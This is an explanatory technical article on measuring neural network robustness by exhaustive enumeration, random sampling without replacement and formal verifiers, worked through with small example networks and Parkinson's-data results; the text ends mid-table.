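# Estimating neural network robustness by exhaustive enumeration, random sampling without replacement and formal verification

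## Perturbation regions and the share of inputs that keep their label

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the measurements in a medical record, and returns one label from a fixed set. Small changes to the numbers can change the label, even when a person would see no reason for it to change. To test a classifier's robustness, an engineer starts from an input that the network labels correctly, decides which altered versions of it should keep that label, and checks whether they do. Most verification tools report only whether some altered version gets a different label. A smaller body of work, called quantitative verification, measures the share of altered versions that keep the label.

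The share of altered inputs that keep their label can be computed or estimated by running the network on every altered input, by running it on randomly chosen ones until time runs out, or by formal reasoning that covers many at once. Downing, Eiers and colleagues (2024) compare these approaches on small medical classifiers in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, using their own tool, VerQ2, for the formal reasoning.

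### How a small network produces a label

The classifiers in that study are feedforward networks with the rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation function. The numbers in the input, called features, feed a first layer of nodes, whose values feed the next layer, and so on to the output. Each node multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The output layer has one node per label, and the network assigns the label whose node has the highest value.

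An invented network with two features, two hidden nodes and two labels is enough to show the arithmetic. Call it P:

- h₀ = ReLU(x₀ + 2x₁ + 0.25)
- h₁ = ReLU(−x₀ + x₁ + 0.5)
- y₀ = h₀
- y₁ = −h₀ + 2h₁ + 0.1875

For the input (0.5, −0.25), the sums inside the hidden nodes are 0.25 and −0.25, so h₀ is 0.25 and h₁ is 0. The outputs are y₀ = 0.25 and y₁ = −0.0625, so P assigns label 0. If the first feature is lowered to 0.25, both hidden nodes are 0. The outputs are then y₀ = 0 and y₁ = 0.1875, so P assigns label 1.

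### Perturbation regions

A perturbation is a change to the input, and the perturbation region is the set of all changed versions that the tester allows. Testers often define the region by limiting how much each feature can change. Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, give each feature i its own limit δᵢ and admit every input whose i-th feature lies between xᵢ − δᵢ and xᵢ + δᵢ for all i. This region is a box around the original input x, and a feature with a limit of zero does not change.

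For images, testers also limit the number of pixels that may change and let those pixels take any value. Such a region grows very fast as the limit rises. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, put the number of ways to choose 5 pixels from a 28 × 28 image at about 2.4 × 10¹², not counting the values those pixels can take. Each choice of pixels defines one box in which only those pixels vary, so a few-pixel region is a very large collection of overlapping boxes. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) starts from that reduction. Testers can also set other conditions. In one set of tests on breast cancer data, Downing and colleagues let five features vary but required one particular feature to stay greater than another.

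The tester has to choose the region by judgment, because no calculation can determine which one is right. Downing (2023), in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, describes the choice as finding modifications that should make no meaningful difference. The tester therefore assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the region, and every later count of errors depends on that assumption. It is easy to accept for a slight change in brightness but harder when a medical measurement may take any value in its range, as in some of the regions below.

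### Fixed-point numbers and the size of the region

If features could take any real value, a box would contain infinitely many inputs, so they could not be counted. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses volume in that case and counts inputs only where the set is countable. Numbers in a computer are always countable, but ordinary floating-point formats contain a great many of them. Single precision has roughly two billion values between −1 and 1.

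*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a fixed-point format with b bits, f of them fractional, as the set of numbers n/2ᶠ where n is a whole number from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. All the VerQ2 tests use b = 8 and f = 4, which gives 256 numbers from −8 to 7.9375, spaced 1/16 apart. For example, the bit pattern 0010.1100 stands for 44/16, or 2.75.

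Values inside the network have the same spacing. Multiplying two numbers with 4 fractional bits gives a product with 8, which the network rounds back to 4. For example, 0.1875 × 0.1875 is 0.03515625, which becomes 0.0625. A sum above 7.9375 becomes 7.9375. Engineers accept this coarseness because the arithmetic takes little computation. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner report in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that fixed-point computation is standard practice for networks on real-time embedded devices. They also found that robustness does not steadily rise or fall as the precision changes, so a result for the 8-bit version of a network applies only to that version.

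In a finite number format, the region contains a finite number of inputs, N. For a box, N is the product of the number of values each feature can take. A feature scaled to run from −1 to 1 has 33 values in the 8-bit format, from −16/16 to 16/16, so two such features give 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. The product grows quickly as features are added, and one region in the VerQ2 experiments contains 3,373,232,128 inputs.

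Let K be the number of misclassified inputs, those in the region that get a different label from the original input. The robust share is then

R = 1 − K/N.

R, the share of inputs that keep their label, runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when no input in the region changes label. For network P, suppose each feature can vary by up to 0.25 from (0.5, −0.25). That is four steps of 1/16 in either direction, so each feature takes nine values and the region contains N = 81 inputs. Checking all of them shows that K = 30 change label, so R = 51/81, or about 0.63.

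### Whether any misclassified input exists, and how many

Traditional robustness verification determines only whether K is zero, while counting finds K itself, which gives more information whenever the region is not perfectly robust. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, illustrate the difference with a two-input network whose output should never fall below zero. The input (1, 0) violates this requirement, and that single violation is enough to show that the region is not robust. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the region's 10,201 points (87.7%) violate it.

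Counting the misclassified inputs in a region is harder in theory than deciding whether one exists. The yes-or-no question is NP-complete: a proposed misclassified input is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Alsmann and colleagues proved that it stays NP-complete for fixed-point networks when the specification consists of linear constraints, so rounding does not make it easier in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting version is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are quick to check. Huang and colleagues showed that deciding only whether R exceeds a chosen threshold falls between the two, in a class called PP. These results concern the worst case and do not determine how long a particular region takes.

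### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A tool for the yes-or-no question can prove that every input in the region keeps the label, find a misclassified input, or reach no conclusion. A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong, and complete if it can settle every case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, an entrant whose developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches true or false if it has enough time.

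A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to prove a true property. The usual cause, according to *FAME* (2026), is that many methods compute limits on the network's outputs that are wider than the range the outputs can reach. If these limits rule out a wrong label, the region is safe; otherwise, the tool returns "don't know". *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) points out that only a complete verifier's failure to certify a region shows that it contains a misclassified input.

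Deng and colleagues prove soundness and completeness as two separate theorems for their few-pixel verifier. The verifier is sound if the optimisation solver it falls back on is sound, and complete if that solver is both sound and complete. Completeness does not limit how long an answer takes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report scoring rules that give 10 points for correctly proving or refuting a property, minus 150 for a wrong answer, and zero for a timeout or an "unknown". A complete verifier that runs out of time therefore scores the same as an incomplete one that returns "unknown".

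In counting, soundness applies to bounds on R. An upper bound, for example, is sound if the true R can never exceed it. Baluta and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a sampling procedure whose answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user picks δ. Such a procedure can still give a wrong answer if the sample is unlucky.

### Two networks for detecting Parkinson's disease

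Downing and colleagues open their paper with a case in which the count changes the picture. They trained two networks to detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 nodes, and network B has two hidden layers of 15. Taking the record of a patient who has the disease, they let two of the 22 measurements take any value in the expected range, which gives the 1,089 inputs worked out earlier. VerQ2, which counts by reasoning about sets of inputs instead of running them singly, produced these results:

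| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.21% | 89.47% |
| Misclassified inputs (K) in the one region | 12 of 1,089 | 273 of 1,089 |
| Robust share (R) in that region | 0.989 | 0.749 |
| Average R over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest R among the inputs analysed | 0.427 | 0.749 |

Both networks fail the yes-or-no test on this patient, which is all a traditional verifier would report. A is far ahead by count on this patient, but over 11 regions B has the higher average, and its worst region is much better than A's worst. B's lowest value, 0.749, equals 1 − 273/1089 to three decimals, so the opening example appears to compare B's weakest region with one of A's better ones.

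A's poor average comes from more than one bad region. If the minima belong to the same 11 regions, leaving out each network's worst gives averages of about 0.95 for A and 0.97 for B, so B still leads, but by less. Eleven regions and one trained copy of each design are too few to say which design is more robust in general. They do show that R describes a network together with a region, so ranking networks also requires deciding which regions count and whether their average or the worst of them matters more. Downing and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who may care most about overall robustness or about one key case.

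### Distance to the nearest misclassified input

Yes-or-no verifiers can also produce a number. When a verifier is run on larger and larger regions around an input, the size at which the answer changes gives the distance from that input to the nearest misclassified one. Counting also measures the share of inputs in a region that keep their label, which this distance does not give.

Compare network P with a second invented network, Q, on the same 81 inputs:

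- h₀ = ReLU(x₀ − 0.4375)
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.3125)
- y₀ = 2h₀ + 2h₁
- y₁ = 0.0625

Q also gives label 0 to the original input (0.5, −0.25). It switches to label 1 only when both features drop by at least one step, which happens for 4 × 4 = 16 inputs, so its R is 65/81, or about 0.80. The nearest misclassified input for both P and Q is (0.4375, −0.3125), one step down in each feature. The two networks therefore get the same result on the yes-or-no test and have the same distance to the nearest error, but P has nearly twice as many misclassified inputs. Downing and Bultan illustrate this with a drawing of two regions whose nearest errors are about equally far away but whose errors differ in density.

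The distance to the nearest error and the share of inputs that keep their label can rank networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, where the one whose nearest error is farther away mislabels most of the region and the other labels most of it correctly. Distance also depends heavily on where the original input lies. Huang and colleagues note that an input close to the edge of a large safe area gets a small safe radius.

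### The attacker who needs only one

Baluta and colleagues themselves raise an objection to counting misclassified inputs: an adversary exploits the weakest link, so perhaps only the nearest misclassified input matters. The objection is sound against an attacker who can search. Network A's 12 errors among 1,089 inputs make it look safe, but an attacker who tries inputs without repeating any will hit an error within 1,078 attempts, and one who can follow the network's gradients may need far fewer. Downing and colleagues write that a network with more misclassified inputs in a region is more prone to adversarial attack, which is true for an attacker who guesses at random but not necessarily for one who searches cleverly.

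R is useful because the yes-or-no test often fails to distinguish between networks. Huang and colleagues cite a well-trained ResNet image classifier on ImageNet for which more than 90% of regions contain a misclassified input when each pixel value may move by 2/255. A test that nearly every region fails can't help anyone choose between networks or tell whether retraining has improved one, but R still can. There is also some evidence that the share of errors is related to how easily a network can be attacked. Baluta and colleagues looked for the largest region in which this share stays below a small threshold, and found that the region's size correlates strongly with the perturbation sizes that leading attacks need. This correlation supports using the share of errors to compare networks, but it doesn't show that a particular input is safe from attack.

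Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that worst-case measures suit security, where someone is trying to cause an error, while the share of inputs that keep their label suits ordinary operation, where disturbances arise by chance and the aim is to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level.

Robustness to chance disturbances, however, depends on how likely each disturbance is. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the label stays the same under a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. R is the special case in which each of the N inputs has probability 1/N. In real disturbances, small changes may be more likely, several features may change together or, as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes, the distribution may vary with the input. The choice of distribution can have a large effect on the result. Network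 P keeps its label on 63% of its region, but if neither feature ever moves by more than one step, it keeps its label on 8 of the 9 possible inputs (89%), and P and Q become indistinguishable. Network B's R of 0.749 means a failure rate of about one in four only if all 1,089 combinations of the two voice measurements are equally likely.

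## Checking every input in the region

Exhaustive enumeration is the most direct way to find the robust share. A program runs the network once on each input in the region and counts the labels that differ from the original one. This count is K, and it gives R = 1 − K/N with no sampling error or approximation. Downing and colleagues call this exhaustive concrete enumeration, because each run uses actual numbers instead of symbols that stand for many numbers.

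Enumeration gives an exact result for the program that ran. It needs no separate model of the network, so the count reflects how that program handles rounding, overflow and ties. Ties can occur easily in an 8-bit network, because any two outputs that reach the ceiling of 7.9375 are equal. The program's tie-breaking rule then decides the label, and a formal method has to reproduce that rule to get the same K. For the same reason, a count doesn't carry over to a different program for the same network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an extreme example, a deliberately sabotaged digit classifier that labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. An R enumerated in 64-bit arithmetic could not be used for a device that runs that network in 32-bit arithmetic.

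A complete run can also provide more than R if the program stores one bit per input to record whether the label changed. For a region of 3.4 billion inputs, this record takes up about 420 megabytes. An engineer can then find the distance to the nearest misclassified input, or weight the inputs by how likely each one is, without running the network again.

### How many inputs a region contains

The number of inputs in a box is the product of the number of values each feature can take. The smallest dataset in the VerQ2 experiments, Iris, has four features scaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives each 17 values in the 8-bit format. Even if all four vary over their whole range, the region has only 17⁴ = 83,521 inputs. At 25 microseconds per input, a speed derived below from the VerQ2 experiments, checking them all takes about two seconds.

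If each of the 22 features in the Parkinson's data can move up to three steps of 1/16 in either direction, each feature has seven possible values and the region contains 7²² inputs, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁸. Checking them all at the same speed would take about three million years.

Extra conditions make a region smaller, but not by much. In the breast cancer tests, the five varying features have 33 values each, which gives 39,135,393 inputs. If the ordering condition compares two of these five features, it allows 528 of their 1,089 combinations. The region then shrinks to 18,974,736 inputs, which take about eight minutes to check.

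For few-pixel changes, the size depends on which pixels change as well as on their new values. In an image with v pixels that can each take q values, the number of images that differ from the original in at most t pixels is

N = Σ C(v, i) × (q − 1)ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to t.

C(v, i) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose i pixels out of v. The factor is q − 1 because a changed pixel has to take a new value. Using q instead would count many images several times, since the boxes for different choices of pixels overlap.

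A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. Changing at most one pixel gives 784 × 255 + 1 = 199,921 images, which take five seconds to check. Changing up to two pixels gives about 20 billion images, which take nearly six days. Changing up to five gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ images, which would take two trillion years at the same speed, or 83 million years on a machine that checked a billion images a second.

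When the inputs are bits, q is 2 and only the binomial coefficients remain. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) studies this case for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. It gives the size of the region as C(m, k) for k flipped bits out of m, and rules out checking the inputs one by one. C(m, k) counts only inputs with exactly k flips, and a region of up to k flips also includes those with fewer. With 100 bits and up to ten flips, the region has about 1.9 × 10¹³ inputs, which would take 15 years to check. The paper also proves that exact counting is #P-hard for these networks, so reducing every weight to a single bit does not make counting easy in the worst case.

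### Three regions from the Parkinson's tests

Downing and colleagues report VerQ2's results for three regions around different inputs to one Parkinson's network, which has two hidden layers of 15 nodes. These regions are large enough to show how the methods differ, and they are the running examples from here on.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with 8 values | 4 | 3 | 5 |
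| Features with 7 values | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Inputs (N) | 3,373,232,128 | 2,951,578,112 | 3,855,122,432 |
| Misclassified inputs (K) | 0 | 374 | at least 10,179 |
| Robust share (R) | 1 | 0.9999999 | at most 0.9999974 |

The paper gives only the total number of inputs in each region. The numbers of features with seven and eight values come from factoring those totals into 8⁴ × 7⁷, 8³ × 7⁸ and 8⁵ × 7⁶. Each product has eleven factors, which fits the main Parkinson's tests, where 11 of the 22 features can move by up to 0.2 in either direction. That range of 0.4 spans 6.4 steps of 1/16. If the program rounds both ends to the nearest allowed number, they are six or seven steps apart, so the feature takes seven or eight values.

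The counts for regions 1 and 2 are exact. In region 2, about one input in 7.9 million is misclassified. In region 3, VerQ2 found 10,179 misclassified inputs but did not rule out others.

### How long enumeration takes

Downing and colleagues estimated the time needed to check every input, without completing the enumeration, by multiplying the average time per input by the size of the region. They did this for 160 regions across 16 Parkinson's networks. The estimates average 80,821 seconds for the 114 regions that VerQ2 proved fully robust, 90,262 seconds for the five where it counted some errors exactly, and 91,523 seconds for the 41 where it reached only an upper bound on R. These averages are about 22 to 25 hours per region, and the total for all 160 is about 155 days. In the 2023 account of an earlier version of the tool, Downing gave 5.42 hours as the time for running every input.

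The three regions in the table average 3.4 billion inputs. Dividing the estimated times by that average gives roughly 25 microseconds per input, or 40,000 inputs a second.

This is slow for such a small network. Almost all the work in running a network consists of multiply-adds, in which the program multiplies a value by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. A network with 22 features, two hidden layers of 15 nodes and two outputs needs

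22 × 15 + 15 × 15 + 15 × 2 = 585

multiply-adds per input. For region 1 that comes to about 2 trillion. Across the 16 networks in the test, the figure ranges from 170 to 2,065 per input. A processor core running at 3 billion cycles a second goes through 75,000 cycles in 25 microseconds, far more than 585 multiply-adds require. Most of the estimated day therefore goes on overhead in the program that runs the network, and a leaner program could avoid much of it.

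Well-written compiled code could plausibly check every input in region 1 within 30 minutes, VerQ2's time limit per region, which would change the outcome. It would have to check 1.9 million inputs a second, 47 times the estimated rate. That requires 1.1 billion multiply-adds a second, and a single 3-gigahertz core has nearly three cycles for each.

The program can also do less arithmetic for each input. The 11 fixed features always add the same amount to each node in the first layer, so the program can compute that amount once. If it visits the inputs in an order where each differs from the last by one step in one feature, it can update each first-layer sum with a single addition. This replaces the first layer's 330 multiply-adds with 15 additions. The answer stays exact because the network rounds only after adding up the products.

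Batching, or running many inputs at once on a graphics processor, could cut the time much further. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, timed the enumeration of altered versions of news items for text classifiers on one such processor, an NVIDIA A100. The largest region had 85,686 versions, and the average item took about 15 seconds with the fastest of their networks, so the processor handled at most 5,600 versions a second. But each version needs about 150,000 multiply-adds per character, or some 30 million for a text of 200 characters. The processor therefore did at most 170 billion multiply-adds a second, and probably far fewer, since most items have far fewer versions than the largest.

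If a graphics processor could sustain 50 billion multiply-adds a second on the Parkinson's network, it would finish region 1 in about 40 seconds instead of most of a day. That rate is assumed, not measured, and because the network is so small, generating inputs and comparing outputs could take up most of the time. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the run would take under seven minutes.

So the day-long estimate is a weak argument against enumerating these regions, but a better one against enumerating slightly larger ones. Going from 22 hours to 40 seconds is a speed-up of about 2,000 times, and adding four features with seven values each would cancel it by multiplying the number of inputs by about 2,400.

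### Enumeration as the reference answer

Researchers use enumeration to check other methods where it is feasible. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) is an early example for text. Its classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative, or sort news items by topic. The allowed changes are synonym substitutions, or typing errors that replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A sentence has finitely many such variants, so the region can be enumerated without rounding.

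One of their examples is "you've seen them a million times", for which they give 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors. The binomial formula reproduces this number. The sentence has 26 letters with one allowed replacement each, and 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951. The largest regions in their character-level tests follow the same pattern:

| Typing errors allowed | Film reviews, largest region | News items, largest region |
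|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 206 | 722 |
| Up to 2 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
| Up to 3 | 1,436,026 | not enumerated |

These sizes include the original sentence and match texts with 205 and 721 replaceable letters. By the same formula, three errors in the longest news item would give about 62 million variants, and four errors in the longest review would give about 73 million. Huang and colleagues stopped enumerating before reaching either number of errors.

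They used enumeration to measure what they call oracle accuracy, the percentage of test sentences that the network labels correctly in every allowed variant. This measure records only whether any variant of a sentence fails, and they did not report the share of variants that fail. Enumeration also revealed a serious weakness in testing by attack. One film-review classifier, trained on adversarial examples, had 74.9% accuracy at three typing errors under HotFlip, an attack that searches for the most damaging substitutions. Its oracle accuracy was only 25.8%. The attack had missed harmful variants for about half of the test sentences, including one that the classifier mislabeled when "your" was changed to "tour".

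Huang and colleagues compared enumeration with interval bounds, a form of bound propagation, and counted the forward passes (complete runs of the network) that each requires. Enumeration takes up to 1,436,026 passes for one review, while interval bounds take two, one for the lower limits and one for the upper. The two methods gave nearly the same accuracy for a classifier that they had trained to suit the bounds, but the bounds were too loose to be useful for ordinary classifiers.

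The figure of two passes leaves out the work of finding the limits on the first layer, which requires passing every single-error variant through that layer. With at most 722 variants this takes little computation, but the amount grows with the number of allowed edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues let an edit insert, delete or replace any character, so their largest single-edit regions contained 33,742 versions for reviews and 85,686 for news. In their tests, interval bounds took slightly longer than enumeration and proved less. On one news classifier, enumeration took 16.15 seconds per item and found that 47.87% of items kept the correct label under every single edit. Interval bounds took 16.76 seconds and proved this for only 27.77%.

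Enumeration was therefore the better method at one edit, but at two edits it ran out of time on every dataset. An attack can also come very close to the exact answer, though it took enumeration to show this. In the same tests, a newer attack called Charmer put that classifier's accuracy at 47.90%, just 0.03 percentage points too high.

### Clearing whole blocks of pixels

Few-pixel regions contain far too many inputs to check one at a time, but a program can still check them exhaustively if each check covers many inputs. If a verifier proves that the label stays the same whatever values 34 particular pixels take, then the label also stays the same when any four of those pixels change. One proof therefore covers all 46,376 ways to choose four pixels from the 34, at every possible brightness.

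The proofs then have to cover every choice of pixels. A collection of blocks in which every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block is called a covering design. The standard small example, the Fano plane, has seven points. With the points labelled A to G, its seven blocks are:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG

Seven blocks of three pixels can be chosen so that every one of the 21 pairs of pixels in a seven-pixel image lies in a block. If no change to the pixels within any one block alters the label, then no change to two pixels alters it either, so seven proofs about blocks can replace 21 proofs about pairs.

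*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* explains that a verifier called Calzone introduced this approach for neural networks. Calzone runs a fast but incomplete verifier on each block. If the proof fails, Calzone splits the block into smaller ones that still cover every set of t pixels inside it, and runs the verifier on those. If the proof fails for a block of only t pixels, Calzone uses an exact but much slower solver. The procedure ends with either a proof for the whole region or a misclassified input.

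The choice of block size involves a trade-off, because larger blocks mean fewer proofs but more failures. CoVerD, the successor to Calzone that the same paper presents, estimates the total time before it starts. In one run on a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with up to four changed pixels, it compared these two coverings among others:

| | Smaller blocks | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 292,561 | 137,561 |
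| Average pixels per block | 34.1 | 41.3 |
| Proofs expected to succeed at about that size | 94.05% | 65.85% |
| Predicted time | 21.20 minutes | 27.92 minutes |

CoVerD selected the smaller blocks. It made 659,326 calls to the fast verifier, including those for blocks that it had to split, and finished in 23.49 minutes on eight graphics processors. It never needed the exact solver. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four pixels from 784, or about 24,000 per call on average. With 256 brightness levels, the region contains about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ images, or about 10¹⁴ per call. The proof also covers brightness values between those levels, because the verifier allows any real value between 0 and 1.

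Calzone and CoVerD use the fast verifier to test each block with all its pixels free to change at once, which is much stricter than the region requires. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) instead uses limits that allow only t pixels in the block to change at a time. Within blocks, these limits succeeded at least as often as the older ones in every comparison, and more often in many. Without blocks, they proved regions robust only for classifiers of handwritten digits, so enumerating blocks was still necessary.

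FocusBranch, a later verifier by Deng and colleagues, can also require only some of the changed pixels to lie inside a block, whereas the earlier tools require all of them to. If five pixels may change, for example, one check might let a particular pixel change together with any four others in the image. On a 784-pixel image, 784 such checks would cover the whole region, and FocusBranch splits only those that fail. Before it starts, it samples possible checks to estimate how often they succeed and how long they take, then uses these estimates to decide how many particular pixels each initial check should specify.

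In tests on 13 image classifiers, FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 instances, or 87.8%. An instance is one image with one limit on the number of changed pixels. The success rate fell from 99.8% at three pixels to 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six (367 of 646). At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 instances, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the 2025 limits and 100 for CoVerD alone. Part of the gain comes from running many checks at once, which the improved CoVerD cannot do. The percentages exclude images for which an attack had already found a misclassified version, so they measure how often the tool settles the remaining cases, not how often the classifiers are robust.

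All these tools stop at the first misclassified input, so they can establish whether R is 1 or less than 1, but not how far below 1 it is. Letting them continue would not be enough to compute R, because the blocks overlap and adding up the errors found in each would count some inputs more than once.

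## Certain bounds from random sampling without replacement

When a region is too large to check completely, a program can still check part of it within a time budget. In random sampling without replacement, the program picks an input at random from those it has not yet checked, runs the network on it, records whether the label changed, and repeats until time is up. By then it has checked n inputs and found that k of them are misclassified.

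Downing and colleagues use this procedure as a baseline and give it the same amount of time on each region as VerQ2 took there. Downing's 2023 account describes the same procedure but calls it concrete enumeration. Sampling without replacement is enumeration in random order that may stop early. If it continues for N draws, the program has run every input and k equals K.

If inputs can repeat, N draws do not enumerate a region of N inputs, because about 37% of them are still unseen. *Simple, Optimal Algorithms for Random Sampling Without Replacement* (Ting, 2021) gives a formula for the average number of draws needed to collect a given number of different items. By this formula, collecting all 3.4 billion inputs of region 1 would take about 22.5 draws per input. Running the network on every draw, at 25 microseconds each, would take 22 days instead of 23 hours, and without a record of the inputs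 already drawn, there would be no way to tell when all of them had been covered.

### The two bounds and their proof

The k misclassified inputs that the program found all lie in the region, so at most N − k inputs keep their label. The n − k inputs that the program saw keep their label also lie in the region, so at least n − k do. Dividing both numbers by N gives

(n − k)/N ≤ R ≤ 1 − k/N.

These bounds are certain because they follow from the results already checked, whichever inputs were drawn. They are also the tightest that the results allow, because the N − n inputs not yet run could all keep their label, putting R at the upper bound, or all change it, putting R at the lower bound.

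The gap between the bounds is 1 − n/N, the share of the region's inputs that the program has not run. Each run narrows the gap by 1/N, by raising the lower bound or reducing the upper one. Suppose a program runs 27 of the 81 inputs in network P's region and finds eight misclassified. The bounds on R, whose true value is 0.63, are then 19/81 and 73/81, or about 0.23 and 0.90.

Statisticians use the same reasoning in auditing. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, consider an auditor estimating the fraction of a company's reported money that is misstated. The misstatements found so far give a minimum, and adding the full value of the unchecked transactions gives a maximum. Both limits hold with probability 1, regardless of the order in which the auditor checks transactions.

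Because transactions differ in value, these bounds allow unequal weights, so they also cover regions where some inputs are more likely than others. In network P's region, suppose the nine inputs within one step of the original have probability 0.1 each and the other 72 share the remaining 0.1. If we run only those nine, we find one misclassified input, so the probability that the label stays the same is between 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights, the same nine runs would only show that R is between 0.10 and 0.99.

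Shekhar and colleagues point out that an auditor who insists on complete certainty should check the largest transactions first and stop when the unchecked remainder is smaller than the required accuracy. When all inputs have equal weight, no order is better than another, and narrowing the gap between the certain bounds to 0.01 always requires running the network on 99% of the inputs in the region.

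### What the proof assumes

The sampled inputs must be distinct. If a region of ten inputs contains one misclassified input and the program counts it twice, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.8, although R is 0.9. A program that allows repeats can still use the formula if n and k count distinct inputs rather than draws.

The network must be deterministic, meaning it gives the same label every time it runs on the same input. Otherwise, an input has no single correct entry in the record and K is undefined. Baluta and colleagues treat each run of a randomized network as a run of a potentially different network.

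Ordinary networks can also break this assumption slightly on a graphics processor. A floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that software may use a different order when it processes an input alone than when it processes the same input in a batch. The outputs can then differ in their last digits, which is enough to change the label when two outputs are nearly equal. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that repeated runs on one device typically agree, but two processor designs may use different orders. A tester can avoid most of these differences by using one device and one batch size throughout. Fixed-point networks like those in the VerQ2 tests avoid the problem of ordering if the program rounds only at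 the end, because sums of whole numbers are the same in any order.

The program also needs the value of N. For a box, N is a simple product, but extra conditions can make it harder to compute, and VerQ2 uses a model counter to do so. An overestimate is safe because a larger N moves the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so both remain true. In the breast cancer tests, a tester who ignored the ordering condition when computing N would use 39 million instead of 19 million. The bounds would still be valid, but they would have moved only half as far from 0 and 1. An underestimate can make either bound false.

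### Inputs that an attack has chosen

The bounds hold for any set of distinct inputs from the region, however the tester chose them, because the proof does not assume random sampling. For example, if an attack finds 500 different misclassified inputs, R is at most 1 − 500/N. The bounds also hold no matter when or why the tester stops, so the tester may stop at the first error.

The choice of inputs determines which bound improves. A perfect attack on network P would run only the 30 misclassified inputs and place R between 0 and 0.63, making the upper bound exact. Running only the other 51 inputs would place R between 0.63 and 1, making the lower bound exact. VerQ2's result for region 3 is also an upper bound based on misclassified inputs. Its solver had found 10,179 different ones when it stopped.

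Random order matters when the tester wants to learn about inputs outside the sample. Suppose a program enumerates region 2 with nested loops, with the eight seven-valued features in the inner loops and the three eight-valued features in the outer loops. After 2.9 million inputs, the three outer features would still have their starting values. The certain bounds would be as wide as for a random sample of the same size, but the errors found would give little information about the rest of the region.

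Random order also slows each run in a lean program, because the shortcut of updating the first layer with 15 additions works only between neighbouring inputs. The program must recompute the contribution of all 11 varying features, which raises the work from 255 multiply-adds per input to 420.

### The difference between k/N and k/n

One sentence in the paper by Downing and colleagues wrongly gives the sound upper bound on R as the number of misclassified inputs found divided by the size of the region. That quotient, k/N, is a lower bound on the misclassified share K/N. The upper bound on R is 1 − k/N.

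For network A in the paper's opening example, a complete run gives k/N = 12/1,089, or 0.011, while R is 0.989. The bound k/N on R is wrong in every region where more than half of the inputs keep their label, because k/N is then below one half and R is above it. The mistake seems to be confined to the sentence that states this bound. The paper correctly calculates its figure for region 3, 0.9999974, as 1 − 10,179/3,855,122,432.

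The sample rate k/n is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs run. If the program drew the inputs at random, k/n estimates the misclassified share of the whole region, but it can be too high or too low. In the example of 27 inputs from network P, k/n is 8/27, which gives an estimated R of 0.70 when the true value is 0.63. If an attack chose the inputs, k/n is not an estimate of that share. The perfect attack on network P would have a sample rate of 1, although only 37% of the region is misclassified.

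Since k/N = (k/n) × (n/N), k/N is the sample rate multiplied by the share of the region that the program has run. When that share is tiny, k/N is tiny too, even if the network makes many errors. Downing and Bultan write that sampling-based methods cannot give sound guarantees of quantitative results. This is true of estimates based on k/n, but not of all sampling-based methods, since both certain bounds are sound. On large regions, however, these bounds are too loose to be very useful.

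### The bounds on regions of billions

VerQ2 took an average of 73.5 seconds on the five regions where it counted some errors exactly, and its limit was 30 minutes. Applying these two budgets to regions 2 and 3, at 25 microseconds per input, gives the following:

| | Region 2, 73.5 seconds | Region 3, 30 minutes |
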